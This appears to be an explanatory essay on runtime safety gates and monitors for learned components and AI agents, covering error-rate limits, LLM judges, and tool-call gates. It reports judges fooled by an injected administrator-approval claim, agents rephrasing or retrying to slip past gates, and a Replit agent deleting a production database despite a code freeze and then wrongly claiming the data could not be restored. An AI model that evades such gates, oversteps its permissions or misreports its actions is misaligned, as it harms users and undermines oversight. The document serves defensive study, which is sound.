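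In one example, an agent proposes a Python script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`. The checker parses the script and derives two conditions, that a package called `dvc` is available and that it provides something called `DVC`. It then inspects the package without running it. The package exists but contains no `DVC`, so the script would fail, and the checker warns the agent that `DVC` is missing.

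In 4,398 recorded runs of one coding agent, Shan and colleagues found 9,595 commands that relied on a false assumption. About 85% of these concerned either files and folders or the names of Python modules and their contents, so a small set of conditions covers most cases.

On 2,508 expert-labelled commands from the failed runs of four agents, the checker caught 1,011 of the 1,401 faulty commands and wrongly flagged 64 of the 1,107 sound ones. A gate that refused every flagged command would have a false admission rate *a* of 28% and a false block rate *b* of 6%. The researchers attribute 288 of the 390 misses to the steps that work out what a command presupposes, for example when a requirement is hidden in an option or in an argument to a library function, and only 13 to the step that inspects the project. The checker also lets a command pass when it cannot establish whether a condition holds,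 which is a reasonable choice for a tool meant to save time.

In 79 tasks where the checker had found a faulty command, blocking that command and letting the agent try again cut the agent's working time by 15.8%. The number of tasks solved was the same with and without blocking, at 48. This is consistent with the conditions establishing only that a command can run, not that running it is a good idea. For example, a command that deletes the customer database meets the condition that the database exists.

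### Ariane 5

These conditions can also hold for years and then become false because someone moves the software to a new system. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. This unit came from the older Ariane 4, with practically the same software.

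Part of that software aligns the unit while the rocket stands on the ground. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could then restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The project kept it to give both rockets the same software, presumably because nobody wanted to change code that worked.

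The alignment code calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. Such an integer cannot exceed 32,767, so the conversion had the precondition that the horizontal bias not exceed that limit. The engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and had reasoned, correctly for Ariane 4, that these values were either physically limited or far from the maximum.

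Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Nobody compared the inertial reference unit's limit with the new trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier's tests of the unit also omitted it, and the simulations of the complete flight used a software model in place of the real units. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

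About 37 seconds after engine ignition began, the value exceeded the limit. The processor detected the error and followed its specification, which required it to report the failure, save a record and shut down after any exception. The standby unit had the same hardware and software, and it had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where switching to a spare makes sense. The active unit's last output was diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned sideways into the airflow and broke apart. The shutdown was meant as a safe response, but it did more damage than the overflow, since the alignment result had no use in flight.

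### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) blame the crash on the lack of a precise specification for the reused module. The limit on horizontal bias appeared in an obscure part of a mission document but not in the code. In Eiffel, they write, the conversion routine would have begun with the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They think this would probably have prevented the crash, because testers could have switched the check on and, most importantly, reviewers would have seen the precondition and checked that every call satisfied it. The check could also have stayed on in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer concede that the limits on computing time would probably have ruled this out.

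Programmers argued about this in an online forum for Ada, the language in which the failed software was written. Eachus (1997) argued that the real problem was that the project reused the software, unchanged and without review, on a rocket for which its assumptions were false. The limits had been appropriate for Ariane 4. In a message quoted in Eachus's *Trust but verify* (1997), Meyer replied that his paper had never suggested doing without simulation, testing or independent reviews. Collings (1997), who had worked on Ariane 4, partly agreed with Meyer. He objected most to a design in which one exception could crash the whole system, and he thought Eiffel's stricter treatment of exceptions had some merit.

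The Inquiry Board's findings make some of Jézéquel and Meyer's reasons look weak. A check that runs during testing detects the fault only if a test supplies an excessive value, and no test of the unit used the Ariane 5 trajectory. An in-flight check would have raised an exception, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. The rocket would have been lost in the same way unless someone had also changed that rule.

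The argument about reviewers is stronger. A visible precondition would have given them a number to compare with the new trajectory, whereas the actual code didn't mention why the protection had been left out. The Inquiry Board came to a similar view without mentioning contracts. It wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating restrictions, and it told the project to identify all assumptions in the code about incoming values. But someone still had to obtain the Ariane 5 trajectory and make the comparison, and the partners had agreed to leave that information out. A written condition makes such a check possible and easy, but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

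The same applies to a gate moved to a new place. Suppose an operator takes the German detector and its monitor from the airfield to a city and changes only the permitted area on the map. Height, speed and camera angle can all stay within their limits while the background changes from plain concrete to cars, trees and street furniture. The researchers restricted flights to the airfield partly because its uniform background made detection easier.

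### When the condition holds and the requirement fails

This happens most simply when the condition tests a proxy, something that usually but not always accompanies the requirement. Regulation 157 tests whether a road bans pedestrians because a ban usually keeps them away, but a driver whose car has broken down may still be walking along the motorway. The range of the training data is also a proxy. A detector trained on thousands of pictures taken from 30 m may still fail to recognise a person lying down if everyone in those pictures was standing.

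A missing variable is harder to notice. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function whose domain has only two parameters, altitude and airspeed, with airspeed given as a Mach number (the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the local speed of sound). The speed of sound depends on air temperature, which the domain leaves out. The function receives Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet and gives a response that would be right for Mach 0.225. Both values are within the specified ranges, so a gate that tests those ranges accepts the input. Kaakai and colleagues think that monitoring may be unable to detect such inputs, since engineers who knew how to recognise them would already have added the missing parameter. A check on the output can sometimes help if the wrong response is also implausible.

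On the last German flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens, and one of their measures detected the blur. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within the limits, and the brightness, saturation and entropy of the pictures were similar to those on other flights. But the edge measure stayed at or below 0.01, compared with at least 0.1 on the flights used for comparison. Without that measure, the other checks would probably have passed a camera with a badly blurred view. The researchers chose the four image measures after interviewing experts on machine perception, so detecting the problem depended on someone having thought of blur.

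A combination of variables can also be unsafe even when each is within its range. The detector's limits allow any speed up to 10 m/s at any height from 20 to 50 m. For a camera pointing straight down, the distance that the image shifts during an exposure is proportional to speed divided by height. At 10 m/s, the shift is 2.5 times as large at 20 m as at 50 m, and it grows further if poor light requires a longer exposure. The fastest planned flight within the limits was at 5 m/s, which at 20 m produces only half the shift that the limits permit. A gate that tests height and speed separately would admit a flight at 10 m/s and 20 m, even though that combination is untested. EASA's definition lets one range depend on another, so the remedy here would be a lower speed cap at lower heights. Ten parameters form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and flight tests can cover only a few of them.

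## How well a gate can tell whether its condition holds

The third premise of the separation argument is that the gate can detect whether its condition holds, with acceptable rates of false admission (*a*) and false blocking (*b*). The difficulty depends mostly on how directly the gate can measure the condition. Some conditions can be checked almost conclusively with a clock or a digital signature. Others depend on a noisy sensor, an inference that an input is unlike the training data, or a judgement about what a text means. Errors generally become more common in that order.

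### Direct measurements

To check a digital signature, a gate runs a fixed calculation on the message, the signature and the signer's public key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key, so *a* is practically zero unless someone steals the key. The gate that enforces the daily spending cap on Ray's payment assistant needs only addition and a trusted clock. Wrong answers from either gate usually come from a stolen key or a wrong clock, because the calculation adds no error.

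Wan and colleagues recommend a similar design for gates that rely on sensors. The gate first works out the range of states consistent with the readings, such as a height between 46 and 50 metres. It then permits only proposals that would be safe at every state in the range. If the second step is a fixed calculation, the gate can permit an unsafe proposal only when the true state lies outside the range. A wider range therefore makes the gate safer, but the gate also blocks more harmless proposals.

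If a gate uses ranges for 13 quantities, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all 13 are right only 51% of the time. Wan and colleagues calculate that each range must extend 2.89 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 1.96, for the whole set to be right 95% of the time.

### When two situations look alike

Suppose a gate lets a drone use its person detector only below 50 metres, and the altimeter's readings scatter around the true height with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The gate should permit the detector at 49.75 m and refuse it at 50.25 m, but the readings at these two heights are very similar. The probability of a reading below 50 m is about 60% at the lower height and 40% at the upper one.

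The total variation distance *d* measures how much the gate's observations differ between two situations. It is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event the gate could observe. For the two heights, a reading below 50 m gives the largest difference, so *d* is about 0.2. A test can always tell the situations apart if *d* is 1, but no test can if *d* is 0, because the observations then have the same distribution.

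In a draft paper, Wan and colleagues derive a limit on every possible gate from this distance. Let *b* be the chance that the gate refuses in the safe situation and *a* the chance that it permits in the unsafe one. The gate then permits with probability 1 − *b* in the first and *a* in the second. Its decision depends only on its observations and perhaps some random numbers of its own, so these two probabilities can differ by at most *d*:

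(1 − *b*) − *a* ≤ *d*, and therefore *a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 1.

With *d* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.01, *b* must be at least 0.79, so the gate must refuse at least 79% of the time in a situation where it should permit. The actual rate can be higher. To keep *a* at 1%, a gate with this altimeter must refuse whenever the reading is above about 47.9 m, which blocks the drone 97% of the time at 49.75 m.

The limit doesn't depend on how sophisticated the gate is. A gate that ignores its sensors and permits a fixed share of proposals at random has *a* + *b* = 1, so a sum close to 1 means the observations hardly help. But the rates in the formula apply to two particular situations, and average rates can be much lower for a drone that rarely flies within half a metre of the limit. They will not be much lower for a component that often operates near the limit.

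More readings help if their errors are independent. The average of 100 such readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and a gate that uses it can keep both *a* and *b* at about 0.6% for the same two heights. Averaging doesn't remove a constant error. An altimeter that reads half a metre too high gives the same readings at 49.75 m as one without this fault gives at 50.25 m. If the gate can't rule out the fault, *d* = 0 and *a* + *b* is at least 1, however many readings it takes.

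Wan and colleagues describe three ways to live with an ambiguity that the gate can't resolve. Consider a car whose sensors cannot distinguish a wet road from one covered in thin ice:

- **Exclude the ambiguous situation by design.** The operator runs the car only where and when the temperature stays well above freezing.
- **Permit only actions that are safe in both situations.** The car drives slowly enough to stop on ice, even if the road is only wet.
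- **Go to the fallback.** The car pulls over or hands control to a driver, provided that this is itself safe.

An operator can also accept a known level of risk. Wan and colleagues leave this option out because their list assumes strict safety requirements. A better sensor, such as a road thermometer, can increase *d*, but a more elaborate calculation on the same readings cannot.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not always errors

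No sensor measures whether a component will work on a particular input, so many engineers test whether the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the component's training data. A detector scores each input, based for example on its distance from the training examples or on the component's confidence, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. One of the monitors in the German drone tests worked this way, comparing pictures statistically with the training pictures.

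Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is difficult because nobody can collect examples of all of them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a learning method, given enough ordinary examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, whatever unfamiliar inputs turn up later. The paper proves that this is impossible in several settings, including some where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. It also gives conditions under which it is possible, so the result does not rule out a good detector for a narrow, well-described task.

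Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether the component is wrong. A component trained to detect people in summer pictures may work well on the first snowy day, although every picture is unfamiliar. It may also miss someone half hidden behind a van in an ordinary summer picture. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) therefore argued in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the component's errors it catches. In their experiments, a very good score for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by that score did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

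Later experiments with software agents point to the same conclusion. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents built on language models write programs for five tasks: two arcade games, a survival game, managing the number of servers behind an online service, and compiling a daily report from several apps. The researchers then changed each environment in ways the agents had not prepared for, and counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score.

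One monitor learned the usual ranges of recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raised an alarm when a run left those ranges. It missed 5% and 18% of the failures in the two arcade games and none in the server task, with false alarms in at most 3% of unchanged runs. But it also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where the program still worked after a change, so a gate that refused on every alarm would stop many programs that still worked.

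A simpler rule raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half its usual level. In the same three tasks, it missed 7% to 9% of the failures and raised an alarm in at most 11% of the cases where the program still worked. It is much better at separating harmful changes from harmless ones, but it can only react after the program has started to fail. It can therefore limit a continuing loss, but it is unsuitable for a gate that must detect a problem before an irreversible action.

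### Agents that check their own assumptions

Some of the programs also contained checks written by the agents, which were instructed to state what each rule in the program relied on and to test at every step whether that still held. The next table gives the results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The last column covers environments that had changed but in which the program still worked, so alarms there were unnecessary, though they did follow a real change.

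| Task | Failures that the checks missed | Alarms where the program still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 23% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 8% |
| Managing servers | 64% | 13% |
| Daily report | 89% | 0% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0 of 8 | 32% |

The percentages are uncertain because some tasks had few programs and few failures. Kangaroo had 22 failures, and the 95% interval for the share missed runs from 13% to 91%. Other models did no better in the tasks where the researchers tested them. Six of them together missed 65% of the failures in the server task.

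In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers. One program checked that the number of divers on board went up by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away from the submarine, it never reached another one, and rescues fell to zero. The check never produced a result, but the program raised no alarm because it failed open, treating a missing measurement as a sign that nothing was wrong.

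Recording how often each check was confirmed, as well as contradicted, greatly reduced the number of missed failures. An alarm based only on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. When it also covered unusual numbers of confirmations, it missed 15%, and false alarms rose only from 3% to 4%. The researchers chose these settings on the same data, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. With the settings unchanged, the method missed 11% to 20% of the failures of other Codex programs, but 48% for the six other models.

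The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers told Codex that only a failed check would call it back to repair the program, the share of missed failures in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in the daily report. Three open-weight models still missed 84% to 100% of the report failures. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its Seaquest monitors caught every failure but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged runs.

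A developer who wants to build a gate on an agent's own checks should therefore break the assumptions on purpose and count how often the checks raise an alarm. High task scores can't replace this test, because nearly all these programs did well before the environment changed.

### Monitors that learn where a component works

Engineers can also train a monitor to predict a component's errors directly. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) used deliberately degraded data to train a monitor that runs beside the component and predicts the safety risk of its output. They tried this on pictures of speed signs. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia (2022) proposed learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD,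 which could give a vehicle time to stop. They improve the monitor by searching for cases it gets wrong and retraining it.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for risks that no sensor measures directly, such as a landing plane getting too close to a vehicle on the runway. The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which lists the states the system could be in, the chance of moving from each state to another, and the chance of each sensor reading in each state. After every reading, the monitor updates the probability of each state and calculates the risk of a violation within a set number of steps.

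The monitor uses a model learned from simulated runs. Some states rarely occur in these runs, so estimates of what happens next can be badly wrong. The model therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities, and the monitor uses the highest risk that these ranges allow. In a test with two robots, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk, relative to an ideal monitor with the true model, for almost half of the observation sequences. The monitor with ranges almost always overestimated it, which is the safer error.

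Even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because a safe state and an unsafe one can produce the same readings. A learned monitor also depends on having the right list of states. In a test based on snakes and ladders, a learned monitor with one variable withheld missed more violations than the ideal one at some alarm thresholds. On the largest airport models, with more than 10,000 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one.

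Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, wanted a monitor whose rules people could read. They ran an existing object detector on driving pictures and recorded when it missed something, along with the weather, road type, time of day, and each picture's blur, brightness and contrast. From 6,127 pictures, a learning algorithm formed ten fuzzy groups, to which a picture can belong to a greater or lesser degree, and attached a rule to each. Two of the rules marked conditions as unreliable, one covering very dark pictures of city streets on clear nights and the other covering one kind of overcast daytime picture. The researchers excluded both conditions from the operational design domain (ODD).

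They then tested the monitor on new pictures within this ODD and scored it against the detector's errors, as Guérin and colleagues had recommended. By their figures, the detector missed an object in about 41% of the pictures. The monitor caught the error in 1.75% of all pictures and missed it in 39.68%, which makes *a* about 96%. It wrongly raised an alarm in 1.4% of all pictures, which makes *b* about 2.5%. The two rates add up to about 0.98, so the monitor did little better than one that raises alarms without using the picture. The researchers classed the missed object as hazardous in about one picture in 200, and the monitor caught none of these cases.

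Salvi and colleagues conclude that the monitor improves safety while keeping the system available, but their results support only the claim about availability. They attribute the small safety gain to the ODD, which had already excluded the unreliable conditions. This explanation is not very convincing, because the detector still made an error in two out of five pictures. Comparisons with the other four monitors they tested are also uncertain. The errors a monitor caught and those it missed should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same pictures, but the totals range from 40% to 47%.

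### Judging what a text means

Some conditions depend on meaning, such as Ray's rule that his assistant must not email personal data. To apply this rule, the gate needs a judge, often another language model. The judge scores how likely each proposed action is to break the rule, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces *a* but increases *b*.

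Suppose a judge gives only three grades, with these frequencies:

| Grade | Emails that comply | Emails that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 70% | 10% |
| Medium risk | 25% | 30% |
| High risk | 5% | 60% |

The best possible gate, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, first blocks the grade with the highest ratio of violations to compliant emails, then the next highest, until *a* is low enough. Blocking only the high grade gives *a* = 40% and *b* = 5%. Blocking the medium grade as well gives *a* = 10% and *b* = 30%. To get *a* down to 5%, the gate must also block a random half of the emails graded low, which raises *b* to 65%.

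Ray applies this result to gates and points out that no other rule or wrapper using the same information can do better. More information, such as the earlier conversation, can improve the best attainable trade-off, though a particular judge may still use it poorly.

### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

In practice nobody knows these frequencies exactly. Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold from a limited number of labelled examples. Ray's version works as follows:

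1. Collect *n* actions that people have labelled as violations, and have the judge score them.
2. Choose a target *t* for the false admission rate, such as 10%.
3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)*t*, rounded down.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the *k*-th as the threshold. If *k* is 0, block everything.

The method assumes that the next violation is exchangeable with the *n* labelled ones, so its score is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs. The gate misses the new violation only if its score is below the threshold. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest labelled score, the chance of a miss is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is no more than the target *t*. With 99 labelled violations and a target of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. This bound holds for any judge, but a poor judge will need a low threshold that blocks a lot of harmless work.

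The guarantee is an average over possible sets of labelled examples and future cases, so a particular threshold can do worse. A strict target also requires many labelled violations. With a 5% target, *k* is 0 unless there are at least 19. If the target applies to a whole task of 20 actions, Ray's simplest method divides it by 20, which raises the minimum to 399. Calibrating on complete tasks avoids this division but requires labelled tasks that resemble future ones.

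An attacker can break the assumption behind the method by making violations look different from the labelled ones. Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text the judges received. With a fixed threshold of 50 out of 100, this raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share rose from 23% to 80%.

### A test of 23 judges

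Ray compared 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents that use tools. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests, which the gate should permit, and 35 were goals that attackers try to plant in an agent's input, which it should refuse. He measured each judge by its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen violation higher than a randomly chosen compliant item, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

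He then calibrated each judge on half of the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 500 random splits. At a 5% target, every gate blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have blocked everything, because the method needs 19 violations and half of 35 is only 17 or 18.

At a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score among those 17 or 18 violations, so a single low-scoring violation could force the gate to block most requests. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the gate missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of compliant requests. At a 20% target, it missed about 14% of violations, but with so few examples the true rate could be as high as 26%. More labelled violations would allow stricter targets and more precise estimates, but they would not make the judges better at separating violations from compliant requests.

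The judges in the test also saw only the instruction, without the conversation or the results of earlier actions, although some of the attackers' goals would be fine if the user had asked for them. Ray examined this in a separate experiment with 123 pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from an untrusted tool in the other. Without the source, a model cannot tell the two apart, so *d* = 0. Given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version higher in 116 pairs, while a model with 3 billion did so in 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

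The areas under the curve therefore apply to isolated instructions and may understate or overstate how well a judge with the full context performs. They also don't determine *b* at a given *a*, because two judges with the same area can differ greatly at the low false admission rates that a safety gate needs. The test set is fixed, so it doesn't capture how an agent changes its next proposal after a refusal.

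## Components that retry, adapt or have another way to act

The fourth premise of the separation argument is that every action passes through the gate and that the gate's verdict holds however the component chooses or repeats its proposals. The false admission rate *a* applies to a single proposal, but a component can usually propose again after a refusal. A language-model agent reads the refusal and tries something else. A planner may generate fifty candidate paths and execute the first one that the gate accepts. Both in effect search for proposals that the gate wrongly admits, even if nobody designed them to.

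### Repeated proposals

Suppose a gate wrongly permits each unsafe proposal with probability *a*, and its errors on different proposals are independent. It refuses *k* unsafe proposals in a row with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

With *a* = 0.05, this probability is 0.40 after ten tries and 0.92 after fifty. Wan and colleagues derive these figures from an example that amounts to a robot facing fifty blocked routes, each with its own sensor that wrongly reports the route as clear 5% of the time. Each test is as accurate as its designer claimed, but a robot that works through the list will probably find a blocked route that the gate permits.

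The result changes if the errors depend on each other. If one faulty sensor makes the gate wrong about every route or about none, further tries add no risk and the chance stays at 0.05. In the worst case the errors never coincide, so each try adds 0.05, and the chance reaches 0.5 after ten tries and 1 after twenty. A developer who knows only *a* therefore can't tell whether the risk over ten tries is 0.05, 0.4 or 0.5. Resubmitting a rejected proposal unchanged will not get it past a judge model that always gives the same answer to the same text. But the agent can rephrase the proposal, and Ray found that rewording what a judge sees can greatly increase its misses.

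The simplest fix is to limit the number of tries and divide the permitted error among them. To keep the total risk at 5% over fifty tries, the gate needs *a* = 0.1% per try, which usually means blocking more harmless proposals. A limit on tries gives little protection if the component can predict the gate's errors. Suppose the gate keeps *a* = 5% and allows the robot only one try. If the robot reads the same fifty sensors as the gate, it can see which route, if any, the gate will accept and propose that one, so its single try succeeds with probability 0.92.

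### Certifying all permitted actions at once

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate work out the whole set of actions it would permit before it considers any proposal. An action is viable if it keeps the system within its rules and leaves the fallback able to take over. With this design, the error that matters is including any non-viable action in the set. The gate is setwise sound at level *s* if the probability of that error is at most *s*.

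The first part of the paper's Theorem 1 shows that this is the right quantity to control. Let B be the event that the set contains a non-viable action.

- Suppose the system executes a non-viable proposal. Only actions in the set can run, so the set contained a non-viable action and B occurred. No component can therefore get such a proposal executed with a probability above P(B).
- Now imagine a component that knows the true state and the permitted set, and picks a non-viable action whenever the set contains one. It succeeds exactly when B occurs, so its probability of success is P(B).

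The worst case over all components therefore equals P(B). Setwise soundness is necessary and sufficient for a limit on bad admissions that holds whatever the component does. In the example with fifty routes, P(B) is 0.92, although each test has an error rate of 5%.

The second part concerns safety over a whole run of T steps. It assumes that the component has no way around the gate, and that the set is bad at step *t* with probability at most *s*ₜ, whatever happened before and whichever component is running. It also needs a safety case, prepared at design time, showing that viable actions and the fallback together keep the system within its rules. If that safety case fails with probability at most η, then

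P(violation during the run) ≤ *s*₁ + … + *s*_T + η.

Here the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A non-viable action lacks a certificate, but it may do no harm, and a system may stay safe for reasons its designers never analysed. For example, a headwind might slow a drone that flies too fast towards a wall. So a system whose gate isn't setwise sound may still be safe, but its safety may depend on which component is behind the gate.

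The sum can grow quickly. A drone that decides ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in about 17 minutes, and a risk of 0.01% at each one adds up to a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing. The range of possible states that Wan and colleagues recommend avoids this sum if the chance that it is wrong at least once during the run is a small probability, Γ. When a fixed calculation derives the permitted set from that range, the limit on the chance of a violation is Γ + η.

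Suppose the range puts a wall between 4 and 6 metres ahead of a drone that brakes at 5 m/s². The drone can stop within 4 metres from any speed up to about 6.3 m/s, so the gate permits only those speeds. It refuses 7 m/s however many times the component proposes it. If the wall is actually 3 metres away, some permitted speeds are unsafe, and the component might propose one on its first try. But the gate can permit an unsafe speed only if the range is wrong, and the number of proposals doesn't affect whether it is.

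The guarantee for the range must hold for every component. An error rate measured on one controller's flights may not hold for its successor, which might fly in places where the sensors work less well. Wan and colleagues raise this objection to methods that calibrate a safety filter on the normal behaviour of one system.

Setwise certification works much better for exact rules than for judgements about meaning. A gate can specify the set "transfers of up to $200 to this recipient" completely and check that it contains nothing forbidden. A judge that scores emails in effect permits every text that scores low enough. That set is practically endless and almost certainly contains a violation, so P(B) is close to 1 even if the judge rarely makes mistakes on ordinary emails.

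The theorem also explains why a gate must not relax when the component reports high confidence. A gate may safely use the component's suggestions to narrow the permitted set, because removing actions from a sound set leaves it sound. But if the gate waives the check above some level of confidence, a component that always reports the maximum can do anything, so no limit below 1 would hold for every component. A developer could measure how well one model's confidence predicts its errors, but would have to repeat the measurement for each new version, which the separation argument was meant to avoid.

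### Routes around the gate

The requirement that the component have no other way to act is much older than learned components. In a 1972 planning study on computer security for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out the idea of a reference monitor. It had to be tamperproof, small enough for people to analyse and test, and impossible to bypass, meaning that it checked every attempt by a program to use data or devices.

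Wan and colleagues show that if a component can bypass the gate and reach the motors directly with probability *p*, the chance of a violation is at least *p* times the rate at which the component chooses harmful actions. Nobody can bound that rate for an unknown component. If *p* is 1% and the component always chooses harmful actions, the chance of a violation is at least 1%, however good the gate is.

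An engineer can trace the wires to a drone's motors, but it is harder to list everything a software agent can do, because one of its tools may be general-purpose. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a payment tool, whose arguments are a recipient and an amount, with a tool that runs any Python program. A gate can determine a payment's effect from its arguments, but it would have to analyse the program to determine what it does. The researchers therefore switched off the Python tool in their longer tests, and their gate had to limit which terminal commands the agent could run.

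The agent's final answer to the user is another route around a gate on tool calls, because the answer is not a tool call. On AgentDojo, the public test set that Ray also used, one of the attacker's goals is to make the agent output a certain sentence. This goal accounts for 36% of the attacks that Tiffany and colleagues count as successful against their gate. Blocking it would take a separate gate on the answer. Wan and colleagues prove their theorem for a single gate and warn that the risk calculation would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels.

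In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents had reached real outside systems from misconfigured tests.

### Rules in a prompt and withheld permissions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a programming agent from Replit. He said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

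Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he said "should never be possible". When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored explicit instructions. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because the agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it.

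Whatever led the agent to run the command, it could do so during the freeze because it still had the access it needed. Fortune reports that the changes Masad announced include automatically separating development and production databases. If the agent's login works only for the development copy, the production database rejects its commands whatever the prompt contains and however the agent words them. This includes commands that nobody thought to forbid, such as a script that deletes records as a side effect. Lim and colleagues got a similar result in their simulated bank when they moved a rule from the instructions to the database commands.

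An agent that changes a production database needs access to it at least for a while, so developers can't simply withhold permission. A login can allow or forbid deletion, but it usually can't express a condition such as "delete this record if the customer asked for it today". To check such conditions, developers put a gate between the agent and its tools.

### Gates around tool calls

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model. The software between the model and the tools is a natural place for a gate because it receives every request before anything happens. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, attach theirs to the loop of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. It can step in before an action, after the result of an action arrives,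 and when the agent finishes. One of their rules reads:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, asks the user for approval. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or prompt the model to re-examine its plan. Prompting leaves the decision to the model, so it gives less assurance than a refusal.

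Wang and colleagues tested the system on a robot agent with household tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the test shows that such rules can cover known hazards but gives little evidence about hazards the rule writers have not considered.

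For a programming agent, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run in response to risky requests. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but the researchers found that these programs did not contain the requested fault. Excluding these, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. People inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless.

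Rules that a language model wrote were less reliable. The rules for programs caught 87% of the risky cases, and some failed because they recognised only the sensitive files named in the model's examples. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a recall of 71%, which would make *a* about 29%. They also report that the rules stopped 95.6% of risky cases, which is hard to reconcile with that recall.

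A rule in AgentSpec describes when to step in, so an action that matches no rule goes ahead. Sapien, built by Tiffany and colleagues at Google, refuses any tool call that its policy does not permit. Before the agent starts, a separate language model writes a policy for the task from the user's request and the tool descriptions. The model sees no emails or web pages at that stage, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the policy. *Agentao* (2026) combines both approaches in a gate that allows a call, asks the user or denies it, and applies its strictest denials before the ordinary rules.

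Sapien's policies are regular expressions that describe permitted sequences of calls, with conditions on the arguments. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then permit a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. The software converts the policy into an automaton, as in Schneider's construction, and checks each call before it runs. When it refuses a call, it reports to the agent which condition failed.

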